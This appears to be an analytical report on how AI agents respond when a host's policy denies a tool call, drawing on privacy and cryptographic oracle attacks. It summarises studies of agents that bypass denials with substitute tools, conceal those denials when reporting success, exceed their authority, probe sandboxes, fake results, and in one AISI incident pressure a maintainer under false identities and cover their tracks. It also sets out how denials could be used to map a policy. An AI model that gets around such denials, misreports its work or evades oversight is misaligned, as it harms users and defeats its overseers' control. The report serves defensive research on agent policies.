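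*A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, 2011) gives a short proof that assumes an attacker with unlimited time and answers that are never off by more than E. The attacker asks about every possible set of people, then goes through every possible list of bits and discards any list that disagrees with some answer by more than E. The true list is never discarded, and any other remaining list differs from it in at most 4E places.

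Among the people whose true bit is 0, the surviving list's count of 1s and the true count are each within E of the system's answer, so they are within 2E of each other. The true count is zero, so the surviving list has at most 2E mistaken 1s. By the same argument, it has at most 2E mistakes among the people whose true bit is 1. In a database of 10,000 people, if no answer is off by more than 20, the attacker gets at least 9,920 bits right.

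Nobody can ask about every subset of 10,000 people, but Dinur and Nissim showed that the attack works on a database of n people with not many more than n random queries, if the errors are much smaller than √n. Any study of n people already has an error of about √n from sampling alone. Researchers would like the noise added for privacy to be smaller than that, but noise that small doesn't protect anyone if they can ask enough questions. Later work reduced the number of queries to a fixed multiple of n and showed that the attack succeeds even if more than a fifth of the answers are wildly wrong.

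If the number of queries stays well below n, noise smaller than √n can be enough. An administrator can therefore give a few accurate answers or many rough ones, but can't safely give unlimited accurate answers to whatever users ask.

### Adding noise and keeping a budget

Differential privacy turns this trade-off into a rule. It compares two databases, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them includes one extra person. A randomised method K for answering queries satisfies the definition if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs:

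Pr[K(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D′) ∈ S]

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and smaller values give stronger protection. With ε = 0.1, including someone's record can make any result at most about 11% more likely. This holds whatever else an attacker knows about that person.

For a count, one person changes the true answer by at most 1, so the system needs only enough noise to hide a difference of 1. The standard method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric and peaks sharply at zero. The typical error is √2/ε, or about 14 when ε = 0.1, however large the database is. An error of that size hardly matters in a count of 50,000 but makes a count of 20 useless.

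The protection has to cover all the answers together. Administrators call the overall limit on ε a privacy budget. If the system will answer ten counts on a budget of 0.1, each answer needs ten times as much noise as a single count would, with a typical error of about 141. But a table that divides people into separate income bands needs no more noise per band than a single count, because each person appears in only one band.

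The guarantee holds even when a user chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers. Neither a tracker nor a reworded query gives the user a special advantage, because every answer uses up part of the budget. The system doesn't have to work out which combinations of queries are dangerous.

Differential privacy limits only the additional risk that a person takes by being in a database. It doesn't guarantee that nobody will learn anything about them. Dwork imagines someone who knows that Alan Turing is two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman. With a database that gives average heights, they can work out Turing's height even if his own record isn't in it.

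Without noise, administrators have to withhold more data. In June, Wang (2026) reported in *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* that a new order banned the US Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from using noise to protect privacy. Census Bureau officials conceded in August that the ban would make some data impossible to publish, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*.

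A host that checks an agent's tool calls can't use noise in this way, because its answers determine which calls run. Random errors would let some forbidden payments through and block some legitimate ones. The host can still keep a running total, as AWS's temporal policies do, but someone has to decide in advance which effects to add up.

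## What do oracle attacks in cryptography show, and how far does the comparison carry?

Attacks on encryption may be a closer precedent for policy oracles than trackers are, because some need only yes-or-no answers. In 1998 a cryptographer showed that an outsider could decrypt messages sent to a secure web server by sending the server a long series of yes-or-no queries. Engineers then spent more than two decades trying to stop servers from revealing the answers.

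### How yes-or-no answers can decrypt a message

RSA, a widely used encryption method, gives a server two keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the server has the private key that decrypts it. RSA works on large numbers, so the sender first packs the message into a block in a layout defined by the PKCS #1 standard. The block begins with two fixed bytes, followed by random filler, a zero byte and the message. After decrypting it, the server checks the layout. In the 1990s some servers returned an error message if the layout was wrong.

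Bleichenbacher's *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS #1* (1998) showed that this error message was enough to decrypt any message an attacker had recorded. Anyone can alter an RSA-encrypted number so that it decrypts to the original number multiplied by a factor they choose. If the server accepts the altered message, the product must begin with the two fixed bytes, so it lies in a known range. That rules out some values of the original number, and further acceptances rule out more until one is left.

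Cryptographers call this an adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack because the attacker chooses each new ciphertext, or encrypted message, based on the server's earlier answers. Bleichenbacher expected the attack to take about a million (2²⁰) queries for a 1,024-bit key. In tests against a simulated server, it took between 300,000 and 2 million.

The attacker spends nearly all of those queries getting the first few acceptances, because a server accepts a randomly altered message only about once in 364,000 tries. After that, the attacker knows enough to choose messages that the server accepts about once in 11 tries. Bleichenbacher's formula gives about 1.09 million queries for the early stage and about 11,000 for the rest. The number of queries also depends on details that nobody chose for security. For some unusual key lengths, more numbers happen to pass the check, and about 8,000 queries would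 be enough.

Vaudenay's *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* (2002) describes a similar weakness in encryption where both sides share one secret key. These ciphers work on blocks of a fixed size, such as eight bytes, so the sender fills the last block with padding that follows a set pattern. A server that reveals whether the padding is correct is a padding oracle. In CBC mode, a common way of chaining blocks together, an attacker can change the hidden text predictably and learn from the server's response whether a guess about one byte was right.

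A byte has 256 possible values, so finding one takes 128 tries on average, and finding all eight bytes of a block takes 1,024. Guessing the whole block at once would take about nine billion billion tries. The attack needs far fewer because the padding oracle confirms each byte separately, like a combination lock that clicks whenever one dial is in the right place.

### Twenty-five years of repairs

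Hal Finney checked three web servers for Bleichenbacher and found that two revealed enough information for the attack. One of those two checked messages thoroughly but sent different error messages for different problems. The obvious fix was to send the same error message for every failure.

TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic, has another defence against padding oracles. A TLS server ends the connection after any decryption error, so an attacker can get only one "no" per connection. Vaudenay called this a "bomb oracle" because it explodes at the first wrong guess. But some programs reconnect automatically and send the same password in the same place each time, which lets an attacker continue on the next connection.

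Using the same error message for every failure did not hide whether the padding was valid either. TLS attaches a tag to each message so the receiver can detect tampering. In one popular implementation, a server that found bad padding skipped the tag check and so sent its error message sooner. The next fix was to check the tag in every case, which made the two response times almost equal. According to the TLS standard, a small difference remained, but "it is not believed to be large enough to be exploitable".

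In *Lucky Thirteen* (2013), AlFardan and Paterson exploited the fact that, for messages of certain lengths, the server finishes slightly sooner if at least two bytes of padding are correct. The difference is a few hundred processor clock ticks, much less than the usual variation in network delays, but an attacker can measure it by repeating the attempt many times. From a machine on the same local network, they needed about 2²³ (8.4 million) connections to recover one block. They estimated that an attacker with malicious code in the victim's browser could recover a web cookie with about 8,000 connections per byte.

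AlFardan and Paterson did not think that the attack on TLS put ordinary users in much danger. But the attack was fully practical against DTLS, a related protocol for uses such as voice calls and games, where an error doesn't have to end the session. They also considered adding random delays to the server's responses, but rejected this because an attacker can average out the delays by taking more measurements.

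The repairs for RSA also left some servers vulnerable. Nineteen years after Bleichenbacher's paper, Böck, Somorovsky and Young, in *The ROBOT Attack*, found vulnerable servers on 27 of the 100 most popular web domains. Besides the wording of error messages, they checked for signals such as a timeout, a dropped connection or an error message sent twice. They demonstrated the attack by signing a message with Facebook's private key without learning the key.

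Kario (2023), in *Everlasting ROBOT*, broke several implementations using only the time they took to decrypt. Red Hat's *The Marvin Attack*, a web page about the same work, explains that a weaker timing signal means an attacker needs more observations. The leaks can be in unlikely places, such as the code in one library that decided which error message to print in debugging mode.

Changing the layout did not remove the problem. Bleichenbacher had recommended a newer layout, OAEP, which resists the original attack. But Manger showed in 2001 that software using OAEP could easily leak a different yes-or-no answer, which would let an attacker decrypt a message in a little over log₂ n queries, where n is the large number in the public key. For a 1,024-bit key, that is just over a thousand queries, compared with about a million for the attack on the old layout.

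Developers still make these mistakes. A padding oracle turned up in the wolfSSL library in April, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5504* (2026). Mbed TLS's *Padding oracle through timing of cipher error reporting* (2025) describes a library that checked padding in constant time but then took varying time to translate the resulting error code.

The designers of TLS eventually stopped trying to repair RSA encryption of keys and CBC mode, and dropped both from version 1.3. For the older version 1.2, *Deprecating Obsolete Key Exchange Methods in TLS 1.2 and DTLS 1.2* (Aviram, 2026) sets out a new internet standard that forbids RSA encryption of keys. This is partly because the countermeasure to Bleichenbacher's attack is so hard to implement correctly that variants of the attack "arise every few years".

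### Encryption that makes the answers useless

Cryptographers already had a definition of security that covered such attacks. Shoup's *14 Years of Chosen Ciphertext Security* traces it to papers from 1991. Until Bleichenbacher's attack, many people regarded the danger as theoretical because it seemed to require a server that would decrypt whatever an attacker sent.

The definition takes the form of a game. The attacker writes two messages of equal length, and a referee encrypts one of them, chosen by a coin toss. The attacker receives the resulting ciphertext, called the target, and has to guess which message it contains. Before guessing, the attacker may have any other ciphertext decrypted in full, including slightly altered copies of the target. The scheme is secure if, for every attacker with realistic computing power, this quantity is negligibly small:

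| Pr[correct guess] − 1/2 |

The game deliberately gives the attacker more information than a real server might, because the referee reveals a whole message rather than one bit about it. A scheme that is secure in the game should therefore also be secure against an attacker who can only ask whether a message is well formed.

A weaker version of the game allows questions only before the attacker sees the target. *Relations Among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 1998) proves that a scheme can be secure in this version but not in the stronger one. Questions tailored to a particular target are therefore more powerful than questions prepared in advance.

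In the same year, Cramer and Shoup (1998) published the first scheme they knew of that was both practical and provably secure in the stronger game under standard assumptions. For encryption with a shared key, Black and Urtubia (2002), in *Side-Channel Attacks on Symmetric Encryption Schemes*, argued for authenticated encryption. Vaudenay had at first considered this excessive, but changed his mind after David Wagner found an attack on a simpler fix.

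Authenticated encryption adds a tag that only someone with the secret key can produce, and the server checks this tag before looking at anything else. An outsider who alters a ciphertext cannot produce a matching tag, so the server rejects every altered message regardless of its padding. The attacker can predict these rejections and so learns nothing from them. For public-key encryption, Bleichenbacher recommended a related property called plaintext awareness, which means that nobody can create a valid ciphertext without already knowing its contents. Decrypting a ciphertext for the person who created it therefore reveals nothing new to them.

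These guarantees hold only if the real server reveals no more than the model allows. Vaudenay found that a padding oracle would expose part of the secret key in a variant of CBC mode that had a security proof. The proof was correct but did not cover attackers with such an oracle. In 2011, Paterson and two colleagues proved that TLS's use of CBC mode was secure, provided that attackers could not tell why a decryption had failed. Two years later, Lucky Thirteen showed that real servers did not meet this condition.

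### How searching a policy differs

Attacks on databases and on encryption both extract a fixed secret, such as Dodd's salary or the contents of an encrypted message, which exists whether or not anyone asks about it. The attacker knows there is something to find, and each useful answer rules out some possibilities. There is also a minimum number of questions the attacker needs on average. For an eight-byte block whose values are all equally likely, that minimum is 64 yes-or-no questions, because the block contains 64 bits.

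A search for an unintended permitted action has no such minimum number of queries. When Lian and colleagues' policy prohibited the tool for moving files, some agents copied the file instead and succeeded on the first attempt. The search also isn't guaranteed to end, because the policy may contain no gap. Published query counts from cryptography therefore can't be used to estimate how long an agent would need.

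The goals also differ, since an agent tries to do something and a codebreaker usually tries to learn something. The closest that cryptography comes to an agent's bypass is the forgery by Böck and colleagues. They produced a signature that only Facebook should have been able to produce, and they never learned the key, much as an agent can split a payment without learning where the limit lies. But a forger needs thousands of answers to produce one signature, while an agent that queries a policy by attempting an action gets the effect as soon as the action is allowed.

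This makes an agent's search harder to notice. Red Hat estimates that decrypting one message takes tens of thousands of connections even in the best case for an attacker, so a server's operator can look for them in the logs. Two payments of $8,000 would not stand out in the same way.

The attacker's position also differs. Authenticated encryption works because the attacker lacks the key, so the server can reject anything the attacker can produce. An agent is an authorised user, like the researcher at the hospital, and the host must accept many of its requests to be useful. Honest agents also run into denials during legitimate tasks, and hiding the reasons would make those tasks harder. By contrast, TLS servers could stop explaining their errors with little harm because honest senders almost never produce badly formatted ciphertexts.

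### Which lessons apply to policies

An agent can combine one-bit answers to infer a number or fact hidden in a policy. If the policy allows $8,000 but refuses $16,000, the limit lies between them, and each further answer can narrow the range.

A search is faster when the answers confirm parts of a guess, as the padding oracle does with single bytes. Suppose a rule allows a call only when three settings are all correct, and each setting has 100 possible values. If every denial identifies the first wrong setting, 300 tries are always enough. If all denials look the same, blind guessing could take a million tries. AWS's sample denial reports only that no policy applies to the request, so it doesn't show which parts of a guess are correct.

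Adaptive questions also work better than a fixed list when searching a policy. An agent asks adaptive questions by default, because it reads each denial before choosing its next call. Running a prepared list of forbidden requests is therefore a much weaker test of a policy than letting an adaptive attacker query it. The gap can be large. In Bleichenbacher's attack, earlier answers raised the chance of acceptance from about 1 in 364,000 to about 1 in 11. Policies have a different structure, so there is no reason to expect the same ratio for them.

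The history of TLS is most relevant to designers who want to hide something about a decision. It doesn't matter for rules that the agent is free to read. A host might use the same wording for a denial and a technical fault so that agents cannot tell them apart. But if it refuses forbidden calls at once and takes several seconds to discover that a tool is offline, an agent can distinguish them by the delay. Other signals include a changed list of tools, a log that the agent can read, or an error that appears only for calls that passed the check. Vaudenay suspected that even a server that silently discarded bad messages might reveal something by not responding.

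Security proofs carry over least well. In cryptography, an oracle is harmless if the attacker could have predicted every answer. A company can meet that condition by publishing its rules in full, along with any data they depend on. An agent could then work out each decision without querying the policy oracle, so the oracle would reveal nothing new. But the agent could still pay the $16,000 invoice in two halves, because the rules permit it.

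The cryptographers' game suggests a better guarantee that policies might offer. The attacker may ask about everything except the target, and the answers together must reveal nothing about it. Under a policy with the corresponding property, no combination of permitted actions would produce the forbidden effect. Cryptographers can prove their version because they can define exactly what the attacker must not learn. A company would have to define the forbidden effect just as exactly, so that the definition covers two payments for one invoice but not two payments for two invoices.

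## What do today's agents do after a refusal?

After a refusal, an agent can stop and tell the user. It can achieve the same effect another way, for instance by copying a file that the host won't let it move. It can persist, making repeated attempts that the host refuses. Or it can map the policy, which means querying it mainly to learn what it allows and forbids, and only then deciding what to do.

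Several teams have measured how often agents take another route after a refusal, and one has counted the denials agents run into during long coding tasks. No published experiment appears to have tested whether agents map a policy on their own initiative. An agent can find an obvious gap, such as a copy tool that no rule covers, without mapping the policy, but it might need a map to find a less obvious one.

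### Telling a denial from a fault

Switching tools is the right thing to do after a technical fault, so an experiment has to show how agents behave after both faults and refusals. Lian and colleagues built 43 scenarios to test this. In each one, a user makes a request, the first tool call fails, and one other tool could produce the same effect. In one scenario, the effect is a payment of $48,500 without the required second approver.

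The researchers kept the request and the tools fixed and varied the reason given for the failure between a policy denial, a technical fault and no stated reason. Each denial message made clear that the host's policy had refused the call. They also varied whether the agent received a one-sentence hint that the other tool could do the job if the first was unavailable.

Nine models went through the scenarios in 23,056 runs, and a script checked whether the agent had used the other tool to reach the effect. After a denial, that counts towards the bypass rate. After a fault, it counts towards the recovery rate. An ideal agent would have a bypass rate of 0% and a recovery rate of 100%. These are the results for the 35 scenarios with ordinary requests, with the hint, if any, in the error message itself:

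| Model | Bypass, no hint | Recovery, no hint | Bypass, hint | Recovery, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 29% | 38% | 100% | 99% |
| kimi-k2.6 | 30% | 67% | 88% | 95% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 22% | 50% | 86% | 99% |
| gpt-5-nano | 15% | 65% | 77% | 97% |
| gpt-6-luna | 19% | 53% | 75% | 94% |
| gpt-5.4-nano | 3% | 17% | 72% | 95% |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 4% | 21% | 46% | 84% |
| kimi-k3 | 18% | 55% | 17% | 62% |
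| deepseek-flash | 6% | 27% | 3% | 43% |

Without a hint pointing them to the other tool, all nine models were more likely to switch tools when the first one had broken down than when the policy had refused the call. The gap ranged from 9 to 50 percentage points, so they evidently took the reason for the failure into account. Five of them still got around the denial in 18–30% of these runs.

When a failure came with no reason, every model's switching rate was within 9 points of its rate after a fault. These agents keep going by default and stop only after a clear denial. A host that gives vague refusals, perhaps to hide its rules, may therefore face more attempts to get around them.

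### What one helpful sentence does

With the hint, the bypass rates of seven models rose from 3–30% to 46–100%. gpt-4o-mini no longer responded differently to denials and faults. The other two models, kimi-k3 and deepseek-flash, did not follow the hint after a denial, but they also recovered from faults less often than the rest. No model combined a low bypass rate with a high recovery rate.

The hint to use another tool had a similar effect when it appeared in the result of an unrelated tool instead of in the refusal. The same seven models then bypassed the denial in 47–97% of runs. Even naming the other tool there, without advising the agent to use it, led gpt-6-luna to bypass the denial in 76% of runs and gpt-4o-mini in 59%. These results suggest that the agents were not just following advice in the refusal, which even a careful employee might take as approval.

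The level of risk made little difference to how often the models bypassed a denial. Lian and colleagues rated 24 scenarios as high-risk, such as disabling multi-factor authentication or exporting every customer's contact details. When the denial included the hint, the nine models together bypassed 62% of high-risk denials and 60% of medium-risk ones. Eight other requests were improper in themselves, such as one to delete the user's own access log. The six OpenAI models still bypassed the denial in 40–80% of those runs.

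In the main runs, the researchers scripted the conversation up to the failure so that every model faced the same situation. The script could have made the agents behave unnaturally, so the researchers also let four models make all their own calls. Three of the four still bypassed the denial in 55–91% of the runs where they encountered it, and deepseek-flash did so in 13%. In these unscripted runs, gpt-6-luna never called an unrelated tool after a denial, so it never saw a hint placed there. Hints are therefore likely to matter more in practice when they appear in the denial itself, where they are hard to miss.

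### The same test with real software

The scenarios used simulated tools, so a "bypass" was a call that would have produced the effect. The vendor-folder test used a real file server, and the researchers checked the disk. Two of its three models often copied the customer file without first trying to move it. The third, gpt-4o-mini, tried the forbidden move every time, so it always received the denial, which stated that customer data must not go into that folder.

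Without a hint, gpt-4o-mini stopped in all ten runs and told the user about the policy. When a hint suggested creating a new file with the same contents, the agent put the file in the folder in nine of ten runs, but each time it used the copy tool instead. The hint seems to have worked by suggesting that the goal was still achievable, and the agent then chose its own method. Forbidding the tools a hint mentions would therefore not have helped.

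In all nine runs, the agent then reported success to the user without mentioning the denial. The host's log would show one refused call followed by an allowed one, which looks the same as an ordinary recovery from an error.

The other two models received a denial in nine runs and stopped every time. In ten more runs, gpt-6-luna declined before trying to write anything, after reading a note explaining that a vendor collected the folder's contents. It was fairly careful here, although it also copied the file unprompted in six runs. In the simulated scenarios, it bypassed 75% of denials with hints. With so few runs of a single task, it is hard to say which result is more typical.

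When the policy covered every writing tool, the agents still tried to copy the file into the folder, but none succeeded. After a denial with the hint, gpt-4o-mini attempted the copy in all ten runs, and the host refused it each time.

### How common this advice is

Error messages commonly include recovery hints, which tell the agent what to do next. Guidance for tool developers recommends them because they help the agent recover from faults. Lian and colleagues examined the 99 most downloaded Model Context Protocol tool servers on one popular software registry and found such hints in at least 26. In three of these, the hint came with a refusal or an access error.

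Policy authors also write hints into denials. At least 62 of 403 distinct denial messages in public policy files for Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, suggested another way to continue the task. Most of this advice is harmless, such as editing a template instead of a file of passwords. But one policy blocks a command that deletes files, with a message advising the agent to use a file manager instead.

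Whether that leads to a bypass depends on what else the policy covers. Most of the shell rules in these files match particular commands, and *One Goal, Many Commands* (2026) suggests that such rules are usually incomplete. It examined lists of forbidden commands that developers use to block seven kinds of operation and found that, for each kind, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists blocked it only in part.

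The host usually gives the agent no separate signal that a message is a denial. Lian and colleagues examined the source code of three hosts, including OpenAI's and Google's, and found that a denial reaches the model in the same form as a tool error, with only the wording different. In their separate tests of defences, removing the hint from denials prevented most of the bypasses.

Some benchmarks may reward agents for working around a denial. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), "permission denied" is one of nine injected faults, and every task has an alternative path built in. An agent may switch tools, find other data or report that it cannot continue. *AgentFaultBench* (2026) is more cautious and says that stopping and reporting a denial may be right even if the task fails. Developers who select models by recovery score could end up favouring those that treat refusals as faults.

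### Whether stronger agents behave the same way

All nine models in the denial experiments were low-cost, and three ran with reasoning switched off. More capable models might be better at respecting a denial, or at finding a way around it.

The most encouraging evidence is from a small study of coding agents that ran with their vendors' permission prompts turned off. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) put a conventional software gate between three agents and a mock online service. In some tasks, the approved route refused the request, while the documentation listed an older route marked "do not use". Other tasks offered a destructive shortcut or contained a planted instruction. The agents tried something forbidden in 5 of 90 runs. All five involved the coding agent OpenCode with a DeepSeek model, and the gate blocked all 11 of its forbidden requests.

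OpenAI's Codex, running gpt-6.1-sol, made no such attempt behind the gate, though it crossed a boundary in two runs of a condition with no gate. These rates are far lower than the bypass rates with hints. But here the alternative route came with a warning instead of a recommendation, and only one of the three kinds of task began with a refusal.

A more capable model does not necessarily take more notice of a refusal. In *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026), a search tool refused unanswerable questions, and the researchers measured how often agents admitted that they had no answer. The refusals raised that rate from 24.4% to 83.7% for three agents, but only from 1.4% to 3.2% for two stronger models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. The stronger models may have been more confident in their own knowledge, and ignoring a search tool's refusal is much less serious than getting around a security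 rule.

The host can matter as much as the model. In *ClawsBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 abandoned 39 runs that it could have continued because it treated a warning that authentication was disabled as an order to stop. In a different host, the same model continued after the same warning. None of these experiments gave a leading model both an explicit denial and a recovery hint, so it is unclear whether the rise to 46–100% applies to such models.

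### Persisting through many denials

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) tested 12 coding agents, several built on stronger models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The agents worked on 89 command-line tasks at three policy levels. The most open level gave them administrator rights and unrestricted internet access. The middle level took away the administrator rights. The strictest level also limited the agents to a fixed list of approved domains and let them write to only a few folders.

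The operating system enforced these limits, and nobody told the agents about them. When an agent hit one, it saw an ordinary error, such as a web server's code for "forbidden" or a message that the file system was read-only. This left the agents in much the same position as those given a failure with no clear reason, and they too kept going.

The strictest policy made seven tasks impossible. On the other 82, the success rate fell from 72.5% at the open level to 65.1%. The share of runs that failed after stopping unusually early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%. Most of the additional failures ran out of time, and most of the rest ended with a wrong solution.

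About a third of the trials with complete logs included at least one denial. Trials with denials from the network block averaged 10.5 denials, and one had 171. Trials with denials of administrator rights averaged 1.4, and those with denials from the read-only file system had exactly one each. The seven impossible tasks, which had no permitted route, averaged about ten denials per trial, including trials with none.

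The network figure probably overstates the agents' persistence. The researchers estimate that 62% of the network denials were repeated attempts to reach a destination that the policy had already blocked in the same trial. Programs that download software often retry automatically, and the logs do not distinguish these retries from an agent's decision to try again. There were no repeated attempts when the error looked final, as with the read-only file system.

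Agents also repeat calls that nobody has forbidden. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) describes an agent that called the same failing tool 12 times in a row after an ordinary fault. A long series of denials may therefore reflect a general tendency to retry.

Sometimes a retry is what the user would want. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) describes a research group that kept part of its code away from a coding agent and recorded 64 denials in seven weeks. In 54 of them, the agent had chained several commands in one line, and the host refused even the harmless ones because one command broke the rules. An administrator who counted those denials as attacks would usually be wrong, because most of them came from ordinary work.

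### Workarounds that respect the policy

To find out why restrictions made tasks more expensive, Davidovich and colleagues ran one agent, GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex, 100 times on each of two tasks under the strictest policy. The median cost roughly tripled on both. After reading all 200 runs, they attributed 97% of the increase to workarounds. The agent gave up on the blocked path and either built the tools it needed from source code or found substitute data.

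Many such workarounds are legitimate. The researchers found a way to complete 82 of the 89 tasks without breaking the strictest policy. The benchmark's own solution still worked for 50 of them. For the other 32, the researchers wrote new solutions, which often installed software in the agent's own folder instead of the system's, or got a package from an approved site because the usual one was blocked. An agent that did the same would be doing its job well by most standards.

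Workarounds didn't always pass the benchmark's checks. On one task, an agent could install the software and compute correct results, but the check failed because it could not detect the installation. On a few others, the check covered only the usual location and rejected valid work in the agent's own folder until the researchers corrected the check.

"Compliant" here means that the operating system allowed the solution. Nobody asked a policy's author whether they would have approved. The answer seems obvious for most of these tasks, but it can depend on the rule's purpose. For example, a company might block a download site, and an agent might then get the same package from an approved site. That respects the rule if the company distrusted the site, but it is an unintended permitted action if the company distrusted the package. The agent sees the same "forbidden" code in both cases.

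The main difference from the vendor's folder is that agents in the coding tasks got an error with no stated purpose, and they usually had good reason to try something else. In the folder case, the agent learned from the denial which effect the company wanted to prevent, and produced that effect anyway. Counting both kinds of workaround together would greatly exaggerate how often agents defy their instructions.

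A blocked agent may also produce an answer without doing the work. One of the impossible tasks required a count based on a dataset that the network policy blocked. In 13 trials, agents submitted the exact expected number and passed. In one trial the researchers examined, the agent had neither downloaded the data nor counted anything. It may have remembered the answer from its training, though this cannot be confirmed from the log.

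Agents have also reportedly tried to get around restrictions for clearly improper ends. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek found agents searching its training environment for leaked answers. After engineers added access controls, an agent tried to read protected files by another route, according to *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026). This single case doesn't show how common such attempts are, and the paper gives no rate.

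### Overstepping when nothing has refused

Agents also exceed their authority when no host has denied anything. These cases show how agents treat limits they have to infer, but not how they respond to a denial.

Lian and colleagues describe one such experiment, *Recovery Gone Too Far* (2026) by Liwen Wang and colleagues. An ordinary fault, such as a rate limit, interrupts the agent's work, and the agent can switch to a substitute tool that may do more than the task allows. For instance, a forced update to shared code can erase another programmer's changes. Agents did more than the task allowed in 23–97% of the risky scenarios. They had received no denial, so they could stay within the task's limits only by checking what the substitute would affect.

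A larger study, *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), gave agents instructions with limits written in plain language. The researchers collected 44 real cases in which an agent had done more than its user authorised, and expanded them into 286 tasks. In one task, the user asks for help with a programming error and suggests consulting a forum. An agent that posts the user's code there from the user's account has gone too far, even if it fixes the error.

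The researchers ran four models in three hosts at two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents acted outside their authority in 19.2% of them. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the combination of model, host and effort, but overall it was almost the same at low effort (19.3%) and high effort (19.1%). In matched tasks, ordinary pressures led agents to exceed their authority more often than malicious instructions did (23.5% versus 17.6%).

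Zhang and colleagues built their tasks from known failures and added pressures that encourage overstepping, so their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them goes too far. The rate for everyday requests could be much lower. They also deliberately left the forbidden actions available in the test environment, so no agent encountered an access control.

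Agents could consult a simulated user, who refused any proposal that went beyond the instructions, but they did so in less than a third of runs. This user could tell them what was acceptable, whereas a policy oracle can only report what the rules allow. Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs where they consulted the user before finishing the task, compared with 21.6% of the other runs. Asking may not have caused the difference, since agents that ask may be more careful anyway.

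The most serious case occurred during security testing by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which agents from seven models had to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

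In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The agent persisted after a refusal, but the refusal came from a person and no written policy was involved.

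AISI found no resulting harm. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and no agent broke out of its sandbox. No one had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In several runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it had to go beyond the challenge's intended scope to solve it. The faulty prompt does not fully explain the behavior, because agents also went beyond the scope in some runs with correct instructions. The 10 runs show what capable agents can do when a task is very hard and few limits apply, but they can't be used to estimate how often an agent would get around a policy at work.

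### Mapping a policy

An agent maps a policy when it makes queries for the sake of the answers. *Causality Laundering* (2026) analyses what an adversary could learn from denials in this way. No one has tested whether agents do this without an adversary, though some published observations come close.

According to *ClawsBench*, agents "systematically probe" the software that runs the test, for example by listing its settings and trying to open its databases. The number of these calls varied widely by host, and Claude Sonnet made 377 in one host and none in another. *RecreationWorld* (2026) reports that agents repeatedly tried to reach the internet or protected files while rebuilding software, but cautions that its counts don't establish that the attempts succeeded or that the intent was malicious. In both cases, the agents were exploring their surroundings, which can reveal what is within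 reach but is different from working out a set of rules.

The coding experiments contain a better example. One task required a statistics package, and in 31 of 36 trials the policy blocked the sites that usually supply it. Davidovich and colleagues report that agents then tried other sites until they found an approved one that had the package. The agents were searching a policy oracle, since each attempt was a query and its answer helped determine the next attempt. They stopped once they had found the package. They didn't need a general picture of the approved list, and nothing suggests that they tried to build one.

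Most of the denials in that study would have been useless for mapping the policy, because they came from repeated attempts to reach a site it had already blocked. An agent trying to learn the rules efficiently would rarely repeat a denied request.

Language models seem able to infer rules from decisions. *Generation, Not Selection* (2026) describes a tool meant to help administrators reconstruct an access policy from a log of decisions. Across ten tests, a model recovered between five and all nine of the underlying rules, exactly or nearly. One of its errors was unavoidable, because the log fitted a broader rule just as well as the true one. The model was given the log and did not choose any of the questions, so the results are evidence that it can infer rules but don't show whether it would choose to.

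Agents may also have easier ways to learn the rules. In *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), which tests agents on office tasks where authority depends on context, the more cautious models, GPT 6 Astra and Sol, looked up the written policy before acting in 93% of runs. Once they had enough evidence, the four strongest configurations correctly handled at least 97% of cases where the action was unauthorised, compared with 55–60% for weaker models. *The Agent Knew* (2026) similarly found that agents built on open-weight models broke a customer-service policy when they had not checked it, but rarely did so after learning that an action was forbidden.

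A test of mapping would need a policy that the agent can query but not read, a task that the policy blocks, and a way to tell mapping from planning. An agent that asks, before starting a long job, whether a $16,000 payment would go through is using permission queries as their designers intended. If it then asks about a series of smaller amounts that match no invoice, it is probably looking for the limit. Researchers could count such questions and compare the count with that for an agent whose payment the policy allows.

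## Do rate limits make the search too expensive?

Many websites lock an account after a few wrong passwords, which makes a strong password practically impossible to guess. A host could limit an agent's questions about a policy in the same way. Whether this would stop a search depends on what the limit counts and how many questions the search needs.

### What each kind of limit counts

A rate limit caps how fast an agent can ask questions, for instance at one a minute. It protects a service from overload and gives people time to notice unusual activity. But an agent that can wait will eventually get all the answers it needs.

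An agent with a query budget of 50 questions gets no more answers once it has used them up, however slowly it asked. The host has to count questions rather than messages, because the OpenID standard lets a caller put several questions in one message. The host should also restrict requests for a full list of permitted actions, since one list can reveal as much as the answers to hundreds of separate questions.

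A limit on attempts also restricts ordinary work, because every tool call is an attempt. A limit on denials avoids this, because the agent can make any number of permitted calls and the host steps in only after a certain number of denials. TLS servers apply an extreme version of this limit by ending the connection after a single decryption error.

A practical rate limit can matter only when a gap takes a while to find, and agents sometimes find one almost at once. In Lian and colleagues' vendor-folder test, the agents that got the file into the folder had been denied at most once.

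### Why the number of questions matters more than their speed

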